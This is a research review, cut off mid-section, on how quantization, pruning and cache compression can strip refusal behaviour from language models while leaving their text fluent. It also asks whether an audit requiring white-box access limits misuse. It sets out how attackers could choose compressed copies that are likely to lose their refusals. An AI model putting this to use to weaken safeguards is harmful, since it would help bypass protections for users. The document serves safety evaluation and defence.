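# Loss of safety behaviour in compressed language models, and how far the need for white-box access limits misuse

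## Alignment, compression and the claim about access

A large language model generates text using billions of learned numbers called weights. Developers usually train these models to refuse harmful requests, and they or others often compress them afterwards to save memory and make them run faster. Compression changes the numbers that the model computes with, so it can also change which requests the model refuses, even if its text stays fluent and its scores on ordinary benchmarks hold steady.

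In practice, a developer tests the safety of the full-precision model, which usually stores each weight in 16 bits, and publishes the results. Someone then compresses the model to about 4 bits per weight so that it fits on a laptop, and people use this copy even though it may never have been tested for safety. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) describes a common shortcut in which engineers screen the compressed copy for quality first and test its safety "only later, if at all", because they assume that a copy that still writes well will also still refuse harmful requests.

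Compressed copies of models are fairly common. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed downloads from Hugging Face, the main site on which developers share models. The standard way to compress a model is quantization, a form of rounding applied to its weights. Among the most popular models, quantized ones accounted for 3.8% of downloads in 2024 and 12.2% in 2025. These figures include image and speech models as well as language models, and downloads are only a rough sign of use. Intermediaries do much of the compression. Three groups that repackage other developers' models so that they cost less to run accounted for over 22% of recent downloads. In a review of its own platform, Hugging Face (2026) concluded that such intermediaries steer "a meaningful portion of what typical users can run".

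For some recent models, the tested version is closer to the one in use. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two models whose post-training, the stage that includes training in refusals, ran with over 90% of the weights already at 4.25 bits each. The developer Kimi used a similar method for its model K2 Thinking and reported every benchmark result at 4 bits. *Kimi K3*, the model card of a 2026 successor with 2.8 trillion weights, also lists 4-bit weights and "quantization-aware training", in which the model learns with the rounding applied. Users can still compress such a model further, and an operator can compress the temporary data that it builds up while it runs.

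### What alignment training changes

Pre-training, the first and longest stage, teaches a model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. A model at this stage will often continue a harmful prompt, because it has learned to continue text of every kind. Alignment training comes afterwards. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and the model is then trained to make the preferred kind of answer more likely. For gpt-oss, OpenAI used deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason through a written safety policy before it answers. In this report, "aligned" means only that such training has taught a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and implies nothing about its deeper goals.

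This training normally adjusts the same weights that carry grammar and factual knowledge, rather than adding a separate safety component. Anything that alters those weights can therefore disrupt the model's refusals.

Engineers who compress a model commonly check it by its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σ log p(token | earlier tokens)),

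where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that in fact came next. A perplexity of 6 corresponds to the uncertainty of a choice among six equally likely tokens, and lower is better. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, give figures for Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, before any compression. The version with alignment training had a perplexity of 7.23 on Wikipedia text, against 6.14 for the pre-trained version, which is slightly worse. Its accuracy on SafetyBench, a set of questions about safe conduct, was 62.6% against 50.3%. An engineer who looked only at perplexity would prefer the model without the safety training.

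### How researchers measure refusals

Researchers usually test a model's safety behaviour by sending it a fixed list of harmful requests, labelling each reply as a refusal or an answer, and reporting the share of refusals, called the refusal rate. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B refused 37.3% of a set of harmful medical requests at 16 bits and 30.7% at 4 bits.

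The drop of 6.6 percentage points equals about one in six of the original refusals, but this is a net figure. If the 4-bit copy also refused some requests that the 16-bit model had answered, it must have answered more than one in six of those that the 16-bit model refused. The conditional flip rate avoids this problem by comparing the models' responses to each request. It is the share of harmful requests refused by the full-precision model that the compressed model answers.

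The results depend heavily on who or what labels the replies. The cheapest method is a program that searches for stock refusal phrases. It misses refusals in unusual wording and can count a reply as a refusal when it opens with an apology and then complies. Many researchers therefore use a second language model as judge. Kadadekar used both methods and flagged any compressed model on which they differed by 20 percentage points or more. A stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4, then relabelled 11,470 replies from the safety tests and agreed with the first judge on 89.9% of them. No human annotators took part, so this figure measures only agreement between two models. OpenAI's grading model applies a slightly different standard, whether the output is unsafe under company policy, so a reply can pass without being a refusal.

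A higher refusal rate is not always an improvement either. *Silent Alarm* (2026) points out that compression can strengthen refusals as well as weaken them, and that models sometimes refuse harmless prompts that sound harmful, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer process. Researchers can distinguish greater caution about harm from a general reluctance to answer only if they also send harmless requests.

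Other measurements use a model's activations, the long list of numbers that each layer produces for every token as text passes through the model. Researchers commonly average the activations over many harmful requests, do the same for harmless ones, and subtract one average from the other. The result is a refusal direction, along which the activations for refused and accepted requests differ. Researchers can compute this direction before and after compression and measure the angle between the two, as Kadadekar did in the hope of spotting dangerous copies without a full behavioural test.

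### How compression works

Language models are compressed mainly to save memory. Rose (2026), in *Quantization from the ground up*, gives the example of Qwen3-Coder-Next, a model with 80 billion weights that takes up 159.4 GB, or about 16 bits per weight. At 4 bits per weight, it would need roughly 40 GB.

Quantization gets there by rounding every number to a coarse grid. Wee and colleagues write the operation as

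Q(x) = s · round((x − z)/s) + z.

Here x is the original number, s (the scale) is the distance between neighbouring grid points, and z (the zero-point) shifts the whole grid up or down. With z = 0 and s = 0.1, three weights fare as follows:

| Original weight | Divided by s | Rounded | Value after quantization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.11 | −1.1 | −1 | −0.1 |
| 0.70 | 7 | 7 | 0.7 |

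The largest weight stays the same and the middle one changes slightly, but the smallest becomes zero, as would any other weight between -0.05 and 0.05.

This happens because the scale is set to fit the largest weight. Four bits can represent 16 values, such as the whole numbers from −8 to 7, so a scale of 0.1 puts the largest weight, 0.70, exactly on the top value. Steps of 0.1 are too coarse for a weight of 0.02, which rounds to zero. With 8 bits, there would be 127 steps between zero and 0.70, each about 0.0055, and the small weight would be stored as about 0.022. Instead of using more bits per weight, engineers can give each small group of weights, often 128, its own scale, so that a large weight reduces precision only within its group.

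The simplest method, round-to-nearest, applies the formula to each weight separately. GPTQ and AWQ, two widely used alternatives, run sample text through the model and use the measurements to keep each layer's output close to the original. If W is a layer's weight matrix and X is its input, the usual measure is the reconstruction error ‖WX − Q(W)Q(X)‖², the squared difference between the layer's output before and after rounding. Some schemes round only the weights, and others also round the activations. W4A4 means 4 bits for both. GGUF, a file format popular for running models on personal computers, offers a range of precisions from about 8 bits down to about 2.

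Pruning removes weights instead of rounding them. It can set scattered individual weights to zero, or cut out larger units such as a channel (one of the parallel computations inside a layer) or a whole layer. In *Wrong Before Right*, Deng (2026) deleted the half of the channels with the smallest weights in one part of the affected layers, and in another experiment dropped 12.5% of the model's layers.

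Low-rank compression replaces a large weight matrix with the product of two thin ones. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers. The product of a 4,096 × 128 matrix and a 128 × 4,096 matrix has the same shape, but the two factors hold only about 1.05 million numbers, a sixteenth as many. The inner dimension, here 128, is the rank. The standard tool is singular value decomposition (SVD), which splits a matrix into components ordered by size so that the largest can be kept and the rest discarded. Structural compression includes low-rank compression, pruning and layer removal. Quantization instead keeps every weight in place and stores it less precisely.

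Operators can also compress the KV cache, which is separate from the model file. The cache stores numbers called keys and values, which the model computes for each token and uses to produce later ones, so that it doesn't have to compute them again. The cache grows with the conversation. In gpt-oss-120b each token adds 1,024 numbers per layer, and half of the 36 layers attend to the whole text. At the model's full length of 131,072 tokens, those 18 layers hold about 2.4 billion numbers, or 4.8 GB at 16 bits, for a single user. Operators can shrink the cache by rounding its entries or discarding some of them. This can change the model's replies even though the weights stay exactly as the developer released them.

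### Access to a model's internals

White-box access is the ability to read a model's weights and internal activations. Someone who has the weights on their own machine can record what each layer computes and can also alter or compress the model. Black-box access is the ability only to send inputs and read outputs, as an ordinary customer of a chat service does. A tester with black-box access can measure a refusal rate but cannot compute a refusal direction.

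Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and white-box access requires nothing more. The term is broader than "open source", which Longpre and colleagues reserve for models whose developers also disclose enough about the training data. Publishing weights is hard to undo. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, it acknowledged that it would be unable to revoke access or add safeguards later, even if attackers retrained the models to stop refusing harmful requests.

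### Deng's claim

In July 2026 Jiaqi Deng, an independent researcher, proposed an audit for aligned models due to be compressed. It checks a model's middle layers for a temporary preference for the wrong answer, the "wrong-dip", and uses this to predict which correct answers structural compression will make wrong. Deng examines the model's internals because, as described above, a test of outputs alone can pass a model whose correct answers would fail after one compression step.

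In a short ethics note at the end of the paper, Deng writes that the audit identifies models whose safety behaviour is fragile under compression, and that its "dual-use exposure is limited since it requires white-box access". Deng adds that the test items are benign and that the work involved no jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals).

A method is dual-use when the same knowledge can be used to protect or to harm. A developer could use the audit to reject a compression method, or to retrain a fragile model before release. An attacker could use it to find which of several models is most likely to lose its refusals when compressed, or to learn which requests to try on a compressed copy. Deng defines neither dual use nor white-box access, but the reasoning seems to be that attackers without the weights cannot run the audit, which limits harmful use.

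The sentence combines two questions that need different evidence. Experiments are needed to establish whether safety behaviour is fragile under compression. The answer may differ between a 4-bit copy and a pruned one, or between model families, and a result on the single-token answers that Deng mostly studied may not carry over to open-ended harmful requests. Whether the access condition limits misuse depends on who can obtain the weights, what those people could learn from the audit that they couldn't learn more simply by compressing the model and trying it, and whether someone without the weights could exploit the findings of someone who had them. Answering one question doesn't answer the other, because refusals might be very fragile even if the audit adds nothing to an attacker's means, or they might survive most compression and the few exceptions might be what an attacker would want the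 audit to find.

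## Why compression can remove refusals while leaving fluent text

Compression methods are designed to keep a model's weights, or the outputs of its layers, close to the original on average. Several theoretical arguments explain how a compressed model can meet that goal and still lose its refusals. Each argument depends on its own assumptions, and a model that doesn't meet them may keep its refusals.

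### What quantization methods minimise

The reconstruction error, ‖WX − Q(W)Q(X)‖², measures how much compression changes a layer's outputs on some sample text, but it has no term for refusals. A change that turns a refusal into an answer adds no more to the error than an equally large change that swaps one synonym for another. The sample text also rarely contains anything to refuse. Wee and colleagues used 128 samples from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and measured perplexity on the same collection.

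Perplexity is an average too, so it can hide severe damage to a few tokens. Suppose compression lowers the log probability of 10 tokens in a text of 10,000 by 5 each, which makes each of them about 150 times less likely. The average log probability falls by only 50/10,000 = 0.005, and perplexity rises by about 0.5%. If those were the tokens that open a refusal, an engineer monitoring perplexity would see almost no change. In practice, Wikipedia text contains hardly any such tokens, so the effect would be even smaller.

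Alignment training may be especially exposed because it often changes weights only slightly. Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DAQ*, give the example of a weight that equals 5.0 after pre-training and 5.3 after further training. Rounding to the nearest whole number takes it back to 5.0, with a squared error of 0.09, and erases the further training. Rounding up to 6.0 would preserve the direction of the change, but at a squared error of 0.49. A method that minimises squared error can't take this into account, because the pre-trained weight cancels out of the calculation:

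(Q(W) − W_base) − (W − W_base) = Q(W) − W.

The example works because the pre-trained weight lies exactly on a grid point. If training had moved the weight from 5.3 to 5.6, rounding would have taken it to 6.0 and enlarged the change. Over many weights at random positions on the grid, these errors roughly average out, so the effect of training is noisy but still present.

Yu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-V3, a large open-weight model, to converse in a distinctive style. This raised its style score from 0.215 to 1.709 on a scale from 0 to 2. Rounding the trained weights in blocks to an 8-bit format lowered the score to 1.081. When the researchers searched for the scaling factor that minimised squared error, the style score fell as low as 0.260, close to its starting value, while the score for general abilities rose from 1.438 to 1.571.

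This shows that a smaller rounding error can accompany a greater loss of trained behaviour, though the behaviour was a style, not refusal. DeepSeek-V3 is also unusual because its developer publishes the weights in an 8-bit format, so they already lay on a grid before the style training, much as in the worked example. A search for the smallest error could have led back to that grid. A model released at 16 bits may lose less of its trained behaviour.

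The compression objective has no term that protects refusals, but with enough bits the error is small everywhere and refusals survive. At 4 bits, however, rounding can harm refusals more than its effect on text would suggest. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, compared rounding with random noise in Llama 3 8B. Rounding the weights to 4 bits raised perplexity from 8.3 to 9.0, and the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer from 10.7% to 21.0%. Random noise that raised perplexity much further, to 13.9, raised that share only to 15.7%. Two other ways of labelling the replies gave the same ordering, with smaller gaps.

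### Refusals in low-energy directions

*Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, 2026) proposes a geometric reason why compression can remove refusals while leaving text fluent. The paper studies the KV cache, but its derivation applies to any activations to which compression adds error.

Let h be a vector of d activations, and call its squared length ‖h‖² its energy. Suppose that refusal depends only on h_S, the part of h that lies along r particular directions. Suppose also that rounding adds noise with an average of zero and the same variance σ² in every direction, with no correlation between directions. The signal-to-noise ratios (SNR) of the whole vector and of the refusal part are then

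SNR_full = ‖h‖²/(dσ²) and SNR_safety = ‖h_S‖²/(rσ²).

Dividing the second by the first gives

SNR_safety = α · SNR_full, where α = (‖h_S‖²/r) / (‖h‖²/d).

The ratio α compares the energy per direction in the refusal part with the average over the whole vector. If SNR_full is 1,000, the noise is typically about 3% as large as the signal, which might leave text fluent. SNR_safety is then 10 if α is 0.01, which makes the noise about 32% as large as the refusal signal, and 1 if α is 0.001, which makes them equally large.

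Refusals are more vulnerable to noise than the rest of the model's behaviour only if α is below 1, which has to be measured. Their dependence on few directions does not guarantee this. If h lay entirely along those directions, α would equal d/r, which is far above 1, and refusals would withstand noise better than other behaviour. In their abstract, Xu and colleagues present a vulnerability 100 to 1,000 times greater as a finding, but in the derivation it is a condition. If α lies between 0.001 and 0.01, it would account for the gap they observed between perplexity and refusals.

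This condition is hard to meet. In a vector of 4,096 activations, the component along a direction with average energy is 1/64 of the vector's length. For a single refusal direction to have α = 0.01, its component would have to be 1/640 of that length, or about 0.16%. A value this low is more likely if a few outlier channels hold most of the energy, because they raise the average. But the directions that matter for ordinary text may then have low energy too, so perplexity may not follow SNR_full, and the argument holds only if it does.

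Measurements related to α suggest that no single value would fit all models. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three models of 8 or 9 billion weights to refuse, each by three methods. At every layer, they divided the distance between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests by the average length of the activations. This ratio varied with the layer, the model and the training method. In Llama 3.1 8B, it peaked around layers 22 to 27 after training on example answers, but rose gradually across layers after training on written safety reasoning. Unlike this ratio, α counts all the energy along a direction, including any part that is the same for harmful and harmless requests, so the ratio may be closer to what a refusal depends on.

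Some evidence supports the assumption that few directions matter. Wang and Miehling (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, found that changing activations along one direction could control safety refusals. However, several distinct directions worked about equally well, so noise along one of them might not be enough to stop a model from refusing. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) adds that such experiments find directions that influence refusals in a particular model on particular prompts. They don't establish that safety has a separate set of directions that stays the same when the weights change.

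The assumption of equal noise in every direction is also doubtful. Xu and colleagues measured 3-bit rounding error along the refusal direction at one sensitive layer in each of two models. The error was 8.2 times as large in Qwen2.5-7B (7.50) as in Mistral 7B (0.91). Total error was 4.5 times as large in Qwen, which explains most of the difference. The remaining factor of 1.8 may mean that Qwen's error pointed more towards the refusal direction. Liu and colleagues' comparison is also hard to reconcile with equal noise, because rounding increased harmful answers more than random noise did, even though the random noise damaged text more.

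### Channels that share a scale

One source of uneven damage is a shared quantization scale. If all the channels in a layer's cache share one scale, the channel with the largest range sets the step size for the rest. With b bits, a range R has 2^b − 1 steps, each R/(2^b − 1) wide. If values fall evenly within each step, the average squared error is the step width squared divided by 12. A channel with a smaller range, R_c, has the same error under the shared scale, although its own scale would give it a finer step of R_c/(2^b − 1).

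From this Xu and colleagues derive how much of the squared error on the channels that matter for refusals would disappear if each channel had its own scale:

share removed = 1 − mean(R_c²)/R².

At 4 bits there are 15 steps. If the largest range is 10, the results for a narrow and a wide safety channel are:

| Range of safety channel | Shared step | Step with its own scale | Share of squared error removed |
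|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.033 | 0.9975 |
| 9.5 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.0975 |

The shared rounding step is wider than the narrow channel's whole range, so all the channel's values may round to the same number, leaving it with no information. Giving the channel its own scale would remove nearly all of this error. The wide channel would gain little from having its own scale, because its step would hardly change. The same arithmetic applies to groups of weights that share a scale.

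The formula doesn't strictly hold for the narrow channel, because the channel's values span less than one step and so can't spread evenly across it. If they all round to the middle of their range, the share is 0.9956, and the conclusion is the same.

A small share means finer scales would help little, but it doesn't mean the damage was large. Under the shared scale, the typical error in the wide channel is about 0.19, or 2% of its range. A model whose refusals depend on such channels should therefore be fairly safe already. Xu and colleagues agree when they introduce their measure, calling these channels "already well-resolved". But in their closing discussion they say that shared scales in these models "crush the very features they must preserve", which doesn't follow from the formula. This could still happen if harmful and harmless requests differed only slightly within a wide range, but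 we can't tell that from a channel's range alone.

The formula also concerns squared error, whereas Xu and colleagues count lost refusals in their experiments. To connect the two, they assume that more distortion always makes a refusal less likely.

### Narrowly won choices

Damage from compression can build up without any visible effect until it changes which token the model chooses. The model scores every candidate for the next token, and in most safety tests it picks the one with the highest score. The gap between the top two scores is the margin. Compression that shifts the scores by less than the margin doesn't change the choice, but a slightly larger shift can.

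Xu and colleagues cite earlier work in which Qi and colleagues found that safety training acts mainly on the first few tokens of a reply. If a single change makes the reply open with agreement instead of an apology, the model is likely to continue with an answer.

Xu and colleagues treat refusal as a score that must stay above a threshold, and the margin as its distance from that threshold. If compression adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation s, a refusal with margin m flips with probability

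P(flip) = Φ(−m/s),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The expected conditional flip rate is the average of this probability over all the requests that the full-precision model refuses.

Suppose a refusal has a margin of 4 and the noise at 4 bits is 1. Going from 4 bits to 3 reduces the number of steps from 15 to 7, so the noise rises to about 2.1. At 2 bits there are 3 steps, and the noise is 5. The probability of a flip rises from 0.003% at 4 bits to 3% at 3 bits and 21% at 2 bits. An engineer who tested only at 4 bits would have no warning of this increase.

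If many refusals have similar margins, they will fail at about the same level of compression. Xu and colleagues suggest that this happens when one layer largely determines whether a model refuses. If many layers contribute, margins should vary more and refusals should decline gradually. They describe this argument as a heuristic because it assumes that the layers contribute independently.

The noise model can't be the whole explanation, because noise centred on zero can never flip more than half of the refusals, however strong it is. In the cache tests by Xu and colleagues, Gemma 2 9B lost 0.8% of its refusals at 3 bits and 91.8% at 2 bits. This abrupt loss still fits the idea of a threshold, but the error must have either pushed consistently towards compliance or accumulated in a way that the formula leaves out.

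There is good evidence that margins matter in other tasks. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) found that compressed models changed their answers to multiple-choice questions mostly when the top two options had been close. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.92 between a full-precision model's uncertainty about a token and how far the quantized copy diverged from the full-precision model at that token, measured on mathematics problems.

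*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Almeida Felicio, 2026) is the broadest study, covering 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models. The number of changed tokens depended on how many margins lay near zero. Compression pushed these small margins down almost exactly as often as up, and most methods shifted them much as random noise would. The study used encyclopedia articles, school mathematics and exam questions, so the result supports the noise assumption for ordinary token choices, but refusals may behave differently.

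Margins also help predict what a compressed model will do instead. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) argues that a small shift promotes whichever option was already in second place. In its tests of models that use software tools, quantization mostly made existing errors more frequent, and only 0.18% of failures were new. If refusals follow the same pattern, a compressed copy will mainly answer harmful requests that the original sometimes answered. Testers could check this without seeing the weights by sending each request to the full-precision model many times with random sampling on.

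A compressed model may also have less room for further error than its test results suggest. *HiFA4* (2026) found that a simple form of 4-bit rounding in a model's attention calculations narrowed the margins even on questions the model answered correctly both before and after the change. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) mentions a proposal by Wu and colleagues that quantization shrinks margins roughly linearly. Shrinking every margin by the same factor would leave every winning token in place, but it would make the choices easier to reverse in a second round of compression. The even split that Almeida Felicio found suggests that margins don't always narrow.

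### Pruning with ordinary text

Pruning raises a related problem, because a method has to decide which weights to remove. Wanda, a common method, runs sample text through the model and scores each weight by multiplying its absolute value by the typical size of its input. It then removes the weights with the lowest scores. The sample is usually ordinary text. Almeida Felicio, for example, used 128 passages of 512 tokens from WikiText-2 for both Wanda and SparseGPT, another pruning method.

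A weight of 0.5 might have a typical input of 0.01 on Wikipedia text but 2 on harmful requests, while a second weight of 0.05 has an input of 1 on both. When calibrated on Wikipedia text, Wanda multiplies each weight by its typical input there, so the first scores 0.005 and the second 0.05. Wanda would remove the first weight before the second, even though on harmful requests the first contributes 1.0 to the layer's output and the second only 0.05. Perplexity on ordinary text would barely change, because the first weight did almost nothing there.

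This argument assumes that some weights matter mainly for refusals, that the sample text barely uses them, and that the remaining weights can't take over their role. Low-rank compression by SVD can remove refusals without any sample text, because it may discard components that hold a small change made by alignment training.

The available evidence on pruning scores is indirect. Liu and colleagues disturbed one layer at a time, with noise or rounding, and measured how much the model's safety suffered. They compared the results with each layer's scores under Wanda and an older criterion, SNIP. The patterns differed, so a layer's pruning score was a poor guide to how fragile safety was there. The comparison covers whole layers, not individual weights, and the researchers computed the scores with alignment in mind. It therefore doesn't test whether ordinary sample text causes the problem.

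### What to expect from tests

If these arguments are right, perplexity should be the least reliable guide to whether refusals survive at moderate compression, where the error is too small to spoil ordinary text but large enough to reverse narrow refusals. Severe compression should damage both the text and the refusals. The compression level at which refusals fail should differ between models, even those with the same architecture, if their developers trained them to refuse in different ways. Finer scales should help most when refusals depend on narrow channels that share a scale with much wider ones.

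Compression should mainly remove refusals of requests that the full-precision model only just refused. If compression error can make refusal either less or more likely, some requests that the full-precision model only just answered should become refusals. *Silent Alarm* cites earlier work in which moderate 4-bit quantization sometimes preserved or even improved a model's trustworthiness, which suggests that compression does not always weaken safety.

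Some models should still refuse after compression. Their refusals may have wide margins or depend on directions with at least average energy, or the models may have several ways of reaching a refusal. Because the theory allows a 4-bit copy either to lose its refusals or to keep them all, behavioural tests alone can hardly refute it. A stricter test would measure α, the channel ranges and the margins in the full-precision model, and use them to predict before compression which copies will lose their refusals.

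## Safety tests of quantized models

The simplest way to find out whether quantization weakens refusals is to send a model the same harmful requests before and after quantizing it. Researchers who have done this got different results. Some 4-bit copies lost most of their refusals, many changed by only a few percentage points, and a few refused more often than the original. Part of the variation comes from the models and rounding methods, and the rest from how the researchers counted refusals and what they used as the original.

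### No method is safest throughout

Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, tested 66 quantized variants of four models on four benchmarks, including their own set of 1,067 difficult, human-curated questions. Four of their six methods round the weights of a finished model, while the other two, QLoRA and STE, also train it further. Both kinds could lower safety, and no method was best across all benchmarks, precisions and models.

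In an earlier version of the study, which tested two models, the safest method at 4 bits depended on the model. QUIK kept Llama 3.1 8B safest but did worst on Mistral 7B, where AWQ did best. At 2 bits, both models usually did better with AQLM, which rounds several weights together, than with QuIP#.

The two methods with extra training did worse on safety, but rounding may not be the cause. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026) cites earlier evidence that even harmless further training can weaken a model's refusals. *Q-resafe* (2025) reports the opposite ranking, with larger safety losses from methods that only round a finished model. Which group is riskier probably depends on what the extra training contains.

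A multiple-choice safety score is weak evidence about whether a model refuses harmful requests, because choosing the safe option from a list and declining a request are evidently different abilities. Kharinaev and colleagues tested a copy of Llama whose weights had been edited to remove its refusals, and its score on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test, was indistinguishable from the original's. Al Hakim and colleagues found that a 4-bit GPTQ copy of Llama 3.1 8B did much worse on SafetyBench, where its accuracy fell from 76.5% to 34.7%, but the share of harmful requests that it answered rose by only 0.6 points on one English test and 1.3 on another.

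Kharinaev and colleagues also had people label 4,268 answers. In the earlier version, they reported that human labels agreed closely with a model judge's, which gives some support to the automated labels in the later studies.

### Copies that pass a quality check

Kadadekar tested whether good quality scores could justify skipping a safety test. The study covers six open models with 1.2 to 7.6 billion weights: two sizes of Llama 3.2, two sizes of Qwen2.5, Mistral 7B and Microsoft's Phi-2. It compares 40 GGUF versions, 5 AWQ versions and 6 GPTQ versions. Six of these 51 served as baselines.

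Each version answered 735 quality prompts and 468 safety prompts. The main quality metric, BERTScore, measures how close an answer is in meaning to a reference answer. The reported changes in refusal rate are all multiples of 1/220, which implies that 220 of the safety prompts were harmful requests.

Kadadekar called a quantized copy a "hidden danger" if its quality stayed within 2 points of the baseline and its refusal rate fell by at least 10 points. In practice, the quality rule only limited how far quality could fall, because several copies that met it had improved by more than 2 points. Nine copies met both criteria, including seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ versions. The refusal rate of another copy, Mistral 7B in the 2-bit format Q2_K, fell by 11.4 points, but it missed the quality limit by 0.12 points.

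The published refusal losses rest on a keyword search. Banterhearts' *Technical Report 142 v3* (2026), a longer report from the project behind the study, also gives figures from a model judge for seven of the nine:

| Model and format | Change in BERTScore | Change in refusals, keywords | Change in refusals, judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 | −44.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 | −37.4 |
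| Phi-2, GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 | −28.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 | −22.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 | −21.8 |
| Mistral 7B, AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 | – |
| Llama 3.2 1B, GGUF Q3_K_S | +1.0 | −13.6 | −3.6 |
| Mistral 7B, GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 | – |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GGUF Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 | −3.6 |

The worst loss is therefore 68 points by keywords and 44 by the judge. Changes in wording probably explain some of the gap, because keywords catch fewer refusals as the wording becomes more varied. In the worst copy, the share of refusals with the most common opening fell by 34 points, and the average refusal grew by 68 tokens. Keywords were a poor measure for Mistral even without heavy compression, differing from the judge by 65 points at one 4-bit setting.

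By the judge's labels, the two GGUF copies lost too few refusals to meet the rule. This seems to conflict with Kadadekar's statement that relabelling by a second, stronger judge changed none of the ten classifications. The five AWQ and GPTQ copies with judge figures still lost between 22 and 44 points, so the finding of hidden losses doesn't depend on keyword labelling, although the size of the losses does.

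The count also depends on the exact threshold. For Llama 3.2 3B in the 4-bit GGUF format Q4_K_M, the refusal rate measured by keywords fell by exactly 10.0 points, while quality fell by 0.9. This meets the rule as written in the paper, but Kadadekar left the model out of the count. Banterhearts states the rule as a loss of more than 10 points, which excludes it.

### Where GGUF copies kept their refusals

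In the 5-, 6- and 8-bit GGUF formats, the refusal rate changed by less than 3 points in every model, according to the judge. None of these 16 copies was a hidden danger. Keyword matching found slightly larger changes, from a loss of 4.5 points in Phi-2 to a gain of 5 in Mistral, both at 6 bits. This is good evidence that mild rounding rarely weakens refusals much in models of this size.

The effect of lower precision varied. At Q2_K, the refusal rate of Llama 3.2 1B, measured by keywords, fell by 57 points, but its quality also fell by 9.6 points, so an ordinary quality check would have detected a problem. In the same format, the refusal rate of Llama 3.2 3B was 16 points above its baseline. *Conclusive Report 138-143*, from the same project, extends the GGUF tests to more than 18 models of up to 14.8 billion parameters and describes quantization below Q3_K_S, a 3-bit format, as catastrophic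 for safety.

Banterhearts concludes that 4-bit AWQ and GPTQ are "categorically more dangerous" than 4-bit GGUF. The data don't fully support this, because rounding wasn't the only difference between the copies tested. The GGUF copies used Q4_K_M, which takes about 4.85 bits per weight, while AWQ and GPTQ take about 4. The researchers also ran the GGUF copies and the baselines in one program, Ollama, but ran the AWQ and GPTQ copies in another, Transformers. If the two programs format prompts differently, the effect would appear as damage from quantization.

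The rise in quality scores suggests that something of this kind happened. In the AWQ copy of Llama 3.2 1B, ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with a reference answer, rose by 25.8 points and coherence by 17.9. Rounding seldom improves a model that much. A change in answer length or prompt format is a more plausible explanation, and either could also change how often the model refuses. Running the 16-bit models in Transformers on the same requests would settle the question. For Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, the baseline was itself an 8-bit copy, which further complicates the comparison.

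Kadadekar's other argument against relying on quality scores is that they don't rise and fall with safety scores in every model. For all 36 pairings of a quality measure with a safety measure, the correlation within a model was positive for some models and negative for others. The correlation between BERTScore and refusals, for instance, was 0.94 in Qwen2.5 1.5B, where both fell, and −0.69 in Phi-2.

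If quality and safety were unrelated, each model's sign would be equally likely to be positive or negative, and all six models would agree only 1 time in 32. About 35 of the 36 pairings would then be mixed by chance alone, so the result is less striking than it sounds. It is still enough to reject the shortcut of using quality scores to judge safety, because no score reliably tracked safety in these models, but it doesn't show that better quality goes with worse safety in any of them.

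### Probes of the models' internals

Kadadekar also looked for a sign inside the models that would identify the dangerous copies. This part of the study covered 17 versions: the 16-bit originals and their AWQ and GPTQ copies. It used four probes:

- The first measured how uncertain each model was about the first token of its reply.
- The second compared the refusal direction before and after quantization.
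- The third looked for changes in the model's confidence.
- The fourth measured rounding error in the neurons that responded most differently to harmful and harmless prompts.

The refusal direction hardly moved. Its cosine similarity to the original stayed above 0.97 in every copy, which corresponds to an angle of at most 14 degrees. Copies that had lost at least half their refusals fell in the same range as copies that had lost few, so the angle could not distinguish them. Uncertainty and confidence didn't distinguish them either.

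The fourth probe did find more rounding error in the selected neurons, 1.39 times as much as in the others, which is far more than chance would explain. But this was equally true of safe and dangerous copies. The selection may also favour neurons with large activations, which could have larger errors for reasons unrelated to safety.

The result may mean that quantization left the refusal direction in place but changed how far harmful requests move the activations along it. A refusal with a narrow margin could then fail without any change in the direction's angle. The probes did not test this, and Kadadekar suggests measuring the direction's strength next. The test also covered only 17 versions, so a correlation would have to exceed about 0.48 to be distinguishable from chance, and the test could have missed a moderate relationship.

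These probes need white-box access, yet they revealed less about which copies were dangerous than a simple count of refusals.

### A screen based on refusal wording

Since the internal probes failed, Kadadekar built a screen from the wording of refusals. It uses four features: the share of refusals that begin with the most common opening, the share of openings that are unique, how evenly the openings are spread, and the average length of a refusal. The screen compares each feature with its value in the original model and combines the changes into a score:

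score = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + w₃φ₃ + w₄φ₄.

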